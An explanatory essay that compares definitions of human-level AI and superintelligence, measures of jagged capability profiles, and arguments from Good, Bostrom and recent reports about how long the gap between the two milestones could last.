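# How short could the gap between human-level and superhuman AI be?

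## What is the gap between human-level and superhuman AI?

Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The gap is the time between the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. Some people expect it to last decades, some expect months, and some think there will be no gap.

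That disagreement is partly about AI and partly about definitions. The gap is the time between two milestones, so its length depends on how each is defined. The first milestone, AI that "matches humans", can mean matching the median person or the top expert in each field, and a system could reach the median years before it reaches the experts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the median person. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses a harder standard, requiring AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. By that standard, Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor who writes about AI, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI.

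Definitions of the gap's end point also differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Genewein and colleagues require more, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts. Two people could agree on every test result for the same machines and still report gaps that differ by years, if one measured from the median person to the expert group and the other from the expert to the best single brain.

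Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs into three categories, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*: slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. A longer takeoff gives society more time to observe human-level AI and adapt to it before superintelligence arrives. Governments could pass laws and replace the ones that failed if takeoff lasted decades, but would have to rely on existing preparations if it lasted days.

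### Capability profiles and jaggedness

An AI system has a capability profile, which is its level at each of many skills, rather than a single overall level. Researchers measure these levels against humans. A profile is jagged when it is far above human level at some skills and below it at others. The weakest skill is the one at which a system is lowest relative to humans, and so the last to reach human level.

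The capability profiles of AI systems in late 2026 are very jagged, with mathematics at the high end. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers over it and announced that the steps are valid.

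*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 kinds of task that require a person to keep looking back at a picture, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other in a photograph. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the items and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs did better, at 24.7% to 50.6%, but still scored far below the human participants. The paper dates from July 2026 and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the scores may already be out of date. Each kind of task has only five items, which makes the scores for single tasks rough, but the overall difference of 85 points between the human participants and GPT-5.5 is too large to be explained by sample size.

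Some weaknesses are harder to score, and a benchmark could easily miss them. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The model read Auden's published scholarship, wrote a page for each of 35 major works and built the website, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. His checks found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the first attempt to fix it was a children's game with bells to ring. The model did not catch either problem itself, though it fixed each within minutes once told. Mollick could not always tell whether the fault lay in the AI's taste or in his vague request. This jaggedness differs from the arithmetic slips and invented facts of earlier models.

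Whether AI counts as human-level depends partly on whether physical work is included. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). That would be a major weakness if housework counted, but most current definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk on why the unevenness may persist, that excluding physical work is itself a large concession to jaggedness. She also doubts that cognitive and physical tasks can be cleanly separated. For example, an experienced laboratory scientist could advise a colleague over a video call, which would count as a cognitive task because it is done remotely, but the advice would draw on decades of working with equipment by hand.

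A profile needs a common scale, since a maths score and a vision score are not in the same units. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely people's scores vary:

$$z = \frac{x_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

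Their worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20. Its z-score was therefore 1.99, meaning it scored about two standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, humans averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 on AIME 2025 and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1, so the weaker of the two skills went from below the human average to above it in one generation.

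Morris and colleagues then define a jaggedness index as the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. A score of zero means that a system performs at the same level on every task, whether that level is bad or superhuman.

Two tasks are far too few to show that AI in general is getting smoother, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers only to illustrate the method. The two scores also use different human standards, which matters for the gap between human-level and superhuman AI. The maths score compares the model with the strong young mathematicians who sit AIME, while the puzzle score compares it with ordinary adults. Morris and colleagues also cap z-scores, at three standard deviations in their example, to stop extreme results from dominating the index. The cap is sensible for finding a system's weak spots, but it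 makes the scale useless for recognising superintelligence, because a system slightly past the cap gets the same score as one vastly past it.

Describing AI as "jagged" is recent. In *Phrase*, O'Toole (2026) traces the term to a 2023 paper that Mollick co-wrote about a "jagged technological frontier", and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024.

### Where the question came from

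The idea that machines might quickly surpass people is much older. In 1965 the statistician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) also guessed that the machine would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks prescient now that neural networks dominate AI. But Good also expected that the machine would probably appear within the twentieth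 century, and it didn't.

Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that already surpasses the cleverest human, so his argument doesn't address the gap, which is the time between human level and that point. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom started from human level instead. He argued that once AI reached that level, AIs would help build better AIs, and superintelligence would soon follow. He added that this could happen even if nobody improved the software. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, a human-level AI would think twice as fast after 18 months and four times as fast after three years. After a few more doublings, it would be what some writers call a weak superintelligence, with roughly the abilities of a human brain but much greater speed.

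Speed is one of three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book, which *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, summarises:

- A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, only much faster. A simulated brain running at ten thousand times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, in an illustration from the book that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints.
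- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Picture a million copies of one competent engineer, dividing up a project that no single engineer could finish.
- A **quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. It would stand to people as people stand to chimpanzees, who would not arrive at algebra by thinking faster.

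Speed, collective and quality superintelligence differ in practice. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the others. Even if he was right, someone who counts speed alone as superintelligence will expect a much shorter gap than someone who requires quality.

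### No gap, a short gap or a long one

The case for no gap starts from the unevenness of AI's abilities. Current models are already superhuman in many respects, so Genewein and colleagues expect that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks". If human-level AI means AI with no skill below human level, it arrives when its weakest skill reaches that level, and by then every other skill has passed it, some of them long ago. A version of this is the capability-merging argument that joining AI's separate specialist abilities in one system would yield superintelligence quickly or at once. The general advantages of computers also support the case. Today's language models can take in several books within seconds, and engineers can copy an AI together with everything it has learned. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion concluded that a machine that merely matched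 the quality of human thinking would be superintelligent immediately.

This works only if human-level AI is defined strictly and superhuman AI leniently. Genewein and colleagues do not conclude that the first AGI will be an ASI. "Superhuman on many tasks" is a weaker claim than "far beyond humans on virtually all" of them, and a system that had only just reached human level at judgment or persuasion would not be far beyond humans at either.

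Those who expect a short gap think AI will still need to improve after reaching human level, but will do so quickly because AI will do the research. In the simple model in Bostrom's book, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. Bostrom expected the difficulty to stay constant or fall around human level, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

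The reading-group guide questions this argument, especially the assumption that AI would reach the crossover quickly. Bostrom expected easy gains partly because a human-level AI that reads very fast could learn a great deal from the internet. The discussion raised the objection that such an AI would probably have read the internet already on its way to human level, as language models did. This removes one source of rapid growth after human level, but it also supports the no-gap view, because the first human-level AI would already have that advantage. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* combines this advantage with self-improvement, suggesting that if a system with vast knowledge and memory gained the flexible reasoning it still lacks and could work on its own code, the leap past human level might be short.

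The gap will probably be long if AI is slow to improve at some abilities. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that AI becomes superhuman at tasks that developers can simulate on a computer for a model to practise. They can do this for Go, programming and formal mathematics, but not for work that depends on how other people will react, or for folding a T-shirt, because nobody can simulate cloth accurately enough. Practice in the real world is slow and expensive. Toner adds that some work, such as business strategy, has no quick way to check whether an answer was good. Toner argues that AI could gain these abilities at very different times, but does not claim that any are permanently beyond it.

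How much the abilities that AI is slow to master lengthen the gap depends on the definition of human-level AI. If human-level AI must match people at everything, a skill that takes twenty extra years to master delays the start of the gap by twenty years, and superintelligence might follow within months. If matching the median person at most tasks is enough, the gap starts earlier and includes the years AI takes to master that skill.

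## Is superintelligence a higher bar than human-level AI?

Superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI in ordinary usage. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), people generally use "superintelligence" for a theoretical AI that surpasses AGI, which would equal human reasoning. But some people use the word for much less capable AI. In September 2026 President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

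Careful definitions of superintelligence and AGI also overlap. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A machine that only equalled humans could therefore be a superintelligence under the bill's definition without being an AGI under OpenAI's.

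These definitions differ in whom they compare AI with, how many tasks they cover and how large a lead they require.

### The main definitions

Genewein and colleagues set one of the lowest bars for AGI, which they define as AI that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level on a five-level scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2024. Genewein and colleagues describe the scale's highest level as requiring AI to outperform individual experts.

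Other definitions of AGI set a higher bar. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require AI to match or exceed "a well-educated adult". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) collect these and other definitions, including OpenAI's, and reject them all. In place of AGI, they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't.

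Read literally, Hassabis's wording would require AGI to match the best specialists in every field, because the cognitive tasks humans can do include some that only a few people can do, such as composing a symphony or proving a new theorem.

Other writers call that superintelligence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, expects superintelligence by 2030 and describes it as AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, sets about the same bar for its milestone of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Although the name suggests AI that is better than the top experts, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, describes it as AI that "matches or exceeds" them at virtually all cognitive tasks.

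Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Their summary uses the phrase "match or exceed", but news reports describe a higher bar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call also wrote "exceeds". The wordings differ on whether the bill covers a system that only matches humans. A court might have to decide this, because some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Neither the summary nor the news reports specify which humans a system would be compared with.

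The bill also counts a system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a test that involves no comparison with people. In principle, a system with very uneven abilities could qualify, such as one that was excellent at hacking and persuasion but very bad at following a rope through a photograph.

Whichever wording applies, the ban would also cover AI that falls short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill outlaws any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so the article concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading labs are developing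 today.

Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar for superintelligence. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in about a tenth of the time or less. With 10,000 experts, that is 100,000 years of expert work in about a year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited technology they could match an ASI by building one and asking it for the answer.

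Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which could set an even higher bar. Under this definition, an AI is superintelligent once it performs as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decided against it, partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

| Definition | Human standard | Breadth of tasks | Margin required |
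|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Any lead |
| AGI, Mollick | Most human experts | Most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer | None |
| AGI, Hassabis | Humans, perhaps including the best specialists | Pretty much any cognitive task | None |
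| ASI, summary by Sanders and Casar | Humans, unspecified | A broad range of tasks | None |
| ASI, the bill as Roll Call reported it | Humans, unspecified | "Across domains" | Any lead |
| TED-AI, as Tadepalli describes it | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
| ASI, Patel | The best human experts | Every field | None |
| Highest level of the 2024 scale, as Genewein and colleagues describe it | Individual experts | Virtually all tasks | Any lead |
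| ASI, Bostrom (1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks | A reliable lead, at about ten times the speed or more |
| SAI, Goldfeder and colleagues | Humans, unspecified | Anything important, including things people can't do | Any lead, after learning |

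Of these definitions, only Bostrom's and Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI require a large lead over humans. The others differ mainly in which people they compare AI with, so most of the difference between "human-level" and "superintelligent" is the difference between an ordinary person and the best specialist in each field.

Genewein and colleagues don't think the exact bars matter much. They treat intelligence as a continuum and take inspiration from a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

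$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, $E$ is the set of all tasks a computer could simulate, and $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is how well the system does at task $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the task, so simple tasks count for more than complicated ones. The score rises smoothly towards a theoretical maximum that no real computer can reach, and the human level has no special place on the scale.

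Genewein and colleagues need only a wide separation between AGI and ASI on this scale, which is reasonable for discussing how AI might get from one to the other. But a wide separation doesn't help measure how long that would take, because measuring a length of time requires a definite start and end.

### Is matching every expert already superhuman?

The argument for "yes" is that no person is the top expert in every field, or even in three or four. An AI that equalled the best number theorist, the best tax lawyer, the best cardiologist and every other top specialist would have a range no human has ever had, even if it surpassed none of them in their own field.

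People who write about AI often talk this way without arguing for it. Tadepalli reports that the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and summarizes this as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." Tadepalli thinks that date is too early but accepts that TED-AI would be superintelligence. The AI Futures Project treats ASI as a further milestone beyond TED-AI, so the summary misstates its TED-AI forecast as a forecast of superintelligence.

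A large university or a national government can already consult a leading expert on almost any subject. An AI that only matched each of those experts would put the same knowledge in one place. That would be enormously useful, but the AI would not prove any theorem beyond the best living mathematician. Bostrom's quality superintelligence requires much more.

Those who think matching human experts is enough can reasonably reply that an AI, unlike a human expert, can be copied and run faster. Genewein and colleagues list copying among the advantages of digital minds. They add that engineers can pause an AI and restore it from a backup, and that similar copies can pool what they learn by directly exchanging updates to their networks. So an AI whose work was only as good as the experts' might soon produce far more of it. Because its abilities would be uneven, its work would probably also be better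 than theirs in many fields.

Defenders of the higher bar can accept all of that and still treat the milestones as separate. If the first expert-level system needed most of a data centre to run one copy at human speed, it would have none of these advantages yet. Even with plenty of copies, the developers would have to get them to work together well enough to beat an entire research field, which might take weeks or decades. Defining the first expert-level system as superintelligent sets the gap to zero by assumption, when people are trying to find out how long it is.

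Genewein and colleagues take a middle position. They briefly remark that a system that matched human experts at a wide range of tasks without surpassing them could arguably count as "a form of artificial superintelligence". They place it between their AGI and their ASI but don't name it, because they don't need finer distinctions in their report. They refer to experts in general, not the top expert in each field, so even a system somewhat weaker than TED-AI would qualify.

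That seems about right. Such a system exceeds every individual human but falls short of human institutions, and people who emphasize different halves of that description could still agree on all of its test scores. But because the system has no name, readers who see "superintelligence by 2030" cannot tell which machine the writer means.

Nobody can run the test for the higher bar in practice, because it would require hiring tens of thousands of experts for ten years and confining them to the technology of 2010. A cheaper test would have an AI redo a decade of a field's past work, but its training data will already include the results.

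Single cases give some idea of what meeting the definition of superintelligence would look like. The mathematician Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which the whole field of mathematics had failed to do since 1859. The case falls short of the definition in two ways. Alpöge took part, so it doesn't show that the model could have done it alone, and the definition requires the same sort of result at virtually all tasks, including those that current models do badly.

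### Objections to the scale itself

Some researchers think that the whole exercise of placing AI below or above "human level" is confused, or that people apply it wrongly.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that human-level AI is already here. They warned against judging AI by a composite of the best experts in every field. The warning is fair for "human-level" AI, because every human being would fail that test.

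One answer is that the composite is the right comparison for some purposes. A hospital choosing between an AI and a cardiologist doesn't care whether the cardiologist knows tax law. To replace people at work, AI has to compete with the specialist in each job, and so with all the specialists taken together. But this doesn't justify using the composite to define *human-level*. If anything, the *Nature* article supports the view that matching every expert is already superhuman, because no human can meet that standard.

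Goldfeder and colleagues object to the claim that human-level AI has arrived. They argue that skill with language is not enough for intelligence, because people also adapt well to unfamiliar places. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. AI cannot yet pass this test. But the test includes physical work, so this objection will persuade only those who think physical skill belongs in the definition.

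Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, raise the deeper objection that human intelligence isn't general in the first place, which makes "human-level general intelligence" a confused concept. People find walking and seeing easy because evolution selected for those skills, and find chess hard because it didn't. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is weak next to a modern chess program, and people call him good only because they compare him with other people. If that is right, the human level is just where one species happens to fall on many different scales, rather than a natural threshold.

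Hassabis and Elon Musk have answered that this objection confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, general intelligence means that a human brain, like a general-purpose computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, not that people are good at every possible task. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people never have enough of any of these, and that with a real brain and lifespan they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

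Both points can be true, and neither has much effect on the length of the gap. One can ask when AI will outperform people at science, law and engineering without believing that human intelligence is general in any deep sense. The argument does more to weaken the expectation that AI will slow down or pause at human level, since there is no obvious reason for it to stop there. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion based on the advantages of digital minds. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs working together.

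Goldfeder and colleagues also criticize definitions at the other extreme, which cover every computable task. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a 1997 result that no single method works best for every problem, and argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. Genewein and colleagues allow for a narrower version of their scale, limited to tasks "of current and future human interest". This largely answers the objection, because the theorem concerns all possible problems, most of which have no pattern and would never be of use to anyone.

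Most definitions in the table are based on what a system can do now. Goldfeder and colleagues base SAI on what a system can learn to do and how quickly, and they argue that speed of learning is easier to assess than performance on an ever-growing list of tasks. This difference could move the date an AI qualifies by years. An AI that knew no accounting but could master it in a week from trainees' materials would fail a test of its current ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, but it might qualify as SAI. SAI still depends on a comparison with humans, since it requires AI to exceed people at "anything important". Two people who disagree about whether comforting a grieving friend is important will disagree about the date.

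Another objection is that "superhuman" mixes up several measurements. One is strength, or how good the results are. CheXNet, a 2017 program for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays, beat three of the four radiologists in its test and lost to the fourth. It was plainly better than most people at the task, but whether that made it superhuman depends on the definition.

A model can be more accurate than people and still cost far too much to replace them. OpenAI's older model o3 scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, well above the human average of 64%, but it did so by attempting each puzzle 1,024 times, at a total cost of about $3,000 per puzzle. A person charges about $5 per puzzle, so o3 was about 600 times as expensive.

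A cost difference like that can add years to the gap if we count a superhuman result only once it is affordable, rather than when it is first achieved. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs 600 times as much as a person would take a little over four and a half years to match the person's cost. They also cite a faster trend, a thirteenfold yearly fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which would cut the wait to two and a half years. Of the definitions in the table, only Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI mentions speed, and none mentions price.

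The usual defence of the word "superhuman" is that some cases are beyond dispute. The best chess programs are rated about 3700, and the best human about 2837. By the rating system's formula, that human would score less than one point in a hundred games against such a program, which runs cheaply on ordinary hardware. When AI leads by that much on every measure, nobody needs to argue about which measure to use. This supports requiring a large margin for superintelligence. "Superhuman" is vaguest when AI is close to the human level, which is where the gap begins and, if the definition requires no margin, also where it ends.

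### The same machines, different gaps

Suppose that everyone agreed on how AI would progress. The dates here are invented:

- In 2027 a system matches the median person at most cognitive tasks.
- In 2031 a system draws level with the top expert in every field.
- In 2055 a system outperforms expert groups the size of a research field, at ten times their speed.

| Start of the gap | End of the gap | Length |
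|---|---|---|
| AGI as Hassabis words it, read literally: 2031 | ASI as Patel describes it: 2031 | Zero |
| AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it: 2027 | ASI as Patel describes it: 2031 | 4 years |
| AGI as Hassabis words it, read literally: 2031 | ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it: 2055 | 24 years |
| AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it: 2027 | ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it: 2055 | 28 years |

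The 2031 system is the first human-level AI in one row, a superintelligence in another, and both in the row where the gap is zero. In the last row, it is a step along the way that reaches neither milestone.

The gap is also zero if "human" in the summary by Sanders and Casar means the median person and most cognitive tasks count as a broad range. The 2027 system would then already be a superintelligence, 28 years before any system meets the highest bar. Chen and his co-authors would move the start of the gap to 2026 or earlier, which makes every gap that ends in 2031 at least five years long.

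## Why would combining specialist abilities produce superintelligence?

According to the capability-merging argument, most of the work of building a superintelligence is already finished. The argument has four premises:

1. AI is already far better than the best humans at many separate skills.
2. Developers can join these abilities in one system without losing much of any of them.
3. The skills that AI still lacks will reach human level, or the system's strengths will make up for them.
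4. A system that is far above humans at many skills, and has no serious weakness, is superintelligent.

The conclusion is that the first AI to reach human level at everything will be a superintelligence immediately, or very soon afterwards.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is superhuman at some skills, and whether developers can combine those skills without making any of them worse is an engineering question. People disagree more about the skills at which AI is not superhuman, and about how weak a superintelligence can be in some areas. The argument has three versions, which treat the missing skills differently.

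### The union version

The simplest way to combine specialist abilities is to join the best AI systems from every field. The combined system would have a wider range of abilities than any single person. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and AlphaGo plays Go, both at a superhuman level. Genewein and colleagues count neither as a superintelligence because each covers a single domain. That objection would not apply to a union of thousands of such systems.

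But a union of specialist systems has no ability that all of them lack. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can employ both people and AI, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human in every productive domain. Joining today's systems would not produce a supercompetent AI, because in some domains the best AI is still worse than the best human.

Combining general-purpose models may add less than expected, because they tend to have the same weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. The systems differed in overall level but had similar relative strengths and weaknesses. Language, general knowledge and social cognition were among their strongest abilities, while planning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are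 out of sight) were among their weakest. Suppose that, on a scale where a human expert scores 1, one model scores 8 in mathematics and 0.3 in planning, and another scores 5 and 0.25. Taking the better score for each skill gives 8 and 0.3, the same scores as the first model alone.

Models may differ more within a single kind of work. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) measures how well language models generate scientific ideas, and proposes combining the strengths of different models to reduce their unevenness. That could generate better ideas, though it wouldn't supply an ability that every model lacks.

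Some researchers doubt that a collection of specialists would be intelligent at all. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when physicists use one inverse square law for gravity, light and electric charge. They contrasted this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". The philosopher Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human expertise would fail the same test. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart patients, and experienced surgeons have no advantage on a surgical simulator unless they have used that simulator before. In one classic experiment, people read a military story whose solution could also be applied to a medical puzzle. Only 3 of 15 solved the puzzle when nobody told them the story was relevant. Kilov concludes that if human experts count as intelligent, so should an "archipelago" of millions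 of specialist modules.

I think Kilov is right about the word "intelligent", but a union would still struggle in practice with tasks that none of its modules covers. A neurologist who is bad at cardiology can retrain, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right to emphasise that kind of learning. If the union can't learn, people will keep finding work that it can't do.

### The weakest-skill version

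The second version is that when AI's weakest skill reaches human level, its other skills will already be far past it, so nothing needs to be combined. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that a "human-level" AI built at that time would have been much better than people at arithmetic. The forecasting project AI Impacts (2014) likewise expected the first human-level system to seem "very super-human". Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* (2026) that worst-case performance is a lagging indicator of how capable AI has become, so people who judge AI by its worst mistakes may be less cautious than they think.

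An example with invented numbers shows what this implies for the gap. Suppose a human expert in each field scores 1, while an AI scores 8 in mathematics, 4 in coding, 1.5 in writing and 0.25 in learning on the job. In one scenario, all four scores double every year. In the other, learning on the job doubles only every eight years.

| Skill | Today | Fast learning, after 2 years | Slow learning, after 16 years |
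|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 | 32 | 524,288 |
| Coding | 4 | 16 | 262,144 |
| Writing | 1.5 | 6 | 98,304 |
| Learning on the job | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The AI reaches human level at everything after two years in the first scenario and after 16 in the second. In both, it is by then far better than the experts at three skills and equal to them at the fourth.

Now suppose that superintelligence requires at least twice the expert's score at every skill. The gap is one year if learning on the job doubles yearly, and eight years if it doubles every eight. In general, if the slowest skill starts at $s$ and doubles every $d$ years, the time until human level ($T$) and the gap after it ($G$) are

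$$T = d \log_2 \frac{1}{s}, \qquad G = d \log_2 m$$

where $m$ is the multiple of human level that superintelligence requires. If $m$ is 8 instead of 2, the gap in the slow scenario grows from 8 years to 24. The scores in mathematics, coding and writing don't appear in either formula. Under this strict standard, AI's enormous lead elsewhere does nothing to shorten the gap.

The formula for $G$ assumes that the last skill to reach human level is also the last to reach the higher bar, which need not be true. If learning on the job doubled yearly but writing took ten years to double, writing would need a little over four years to get from 1.5 to 2. Writing, though above human level from the start, would then lengthen the gap from one year to about two.

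The gap is instead less than zero if a high average is enough for superintelligence. The AI's average score is already 3.4, above the bar of 2, while it is still at a quarter of human level in learning on the job. It would therefore count as superintelligent before it became human-level at everything. So the weakest-skill version gives a gap near zero only if superintelligence means a high average with no skill below human level, rather than a wide lead at everything.

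An average can be a poor guide to what a system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI on ten broad abilities, with 100% meaning the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5, now well over a year old, scored 57% overall but zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system scoring 90% overall would be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia if it still scored zero on memory. AI Impacts argues that judging machines by their total value can mislead in a similar way, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and so a microscope might count as superhuman.

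The invented scores also obscure a measurement problem, since nobody knows what it would mean to be half a million times better than an expert at mathematics. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more modest measure, the percentage of a sample of adults that an AI outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. This could show when AI passes the median person on all ten, and so when the gap starts, under one definition. But percentages stop at 100, so like capped z-scores they couldn't show when the gap ends.

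### Why one weak skill can hide the others

The best support for the weakest-skill version comes from jobs that require many steps in a row. Coey models such a job as a chain of steps whose chances of success multiply. If a job has ten steps and a human expert succeeds at each 95% of the time, the expert completes the whole job about 60% of the time. An AI that succeeds at nine of the steps 99.9% of the time, but at the tenth only 10% of the time, completes the job about 10% of the time and looks far worse than the expert.

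If the AI then improves to 95% at the tenth step, it completes the job 94% of the time. Matching the expert at that one skill takes it from much worse than the expert at the job to much better. Someone who watched only the results would see almost no gap between subhuman and superhuman performance.

However, a person could have done the tenth step all along. Coey notes that if the work is easy to divide, each task can go to the human or the AI, whichever is better at it. Together they would complete the job 94% of the time, years before the AI could do so alone. Some jobs are too messy to divide this way, and the AI's last missing skill would matter more in those.

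An AI's weakest skill also limits it only in work that requires that skill. Coey imagines an AI that can reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what physicists knew in 1904, but is still worse than the best human at selling business software. This AI would fail a test of human-level ability at everything, but the failure would matter little to most physicists. AI could therefore become superhuman at physics long before it reached human level at sales.

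### The computer-plus-language version

The economist Noah Smith thinks this combination has already happened. In an article that Asia Times republished in 2026, he writes that long before modern AI, computers could store vast amounts of information and calculate much faster than people. In the 1970s, mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem by checking more cases than anyone could check by hand. But computers couldn't handle language, concepts or loosely defined patterns.

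Language models supplied those abilities at roughly human level. Smith calls this a possible "last mile" because human-level language ability became superhuman once it was combined with a computer's speed and memory. An AI can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and draw out many of its conclusions, which no human can do. Scientific American described a similar combination as a future possibility, but Smith thinks it already exists.

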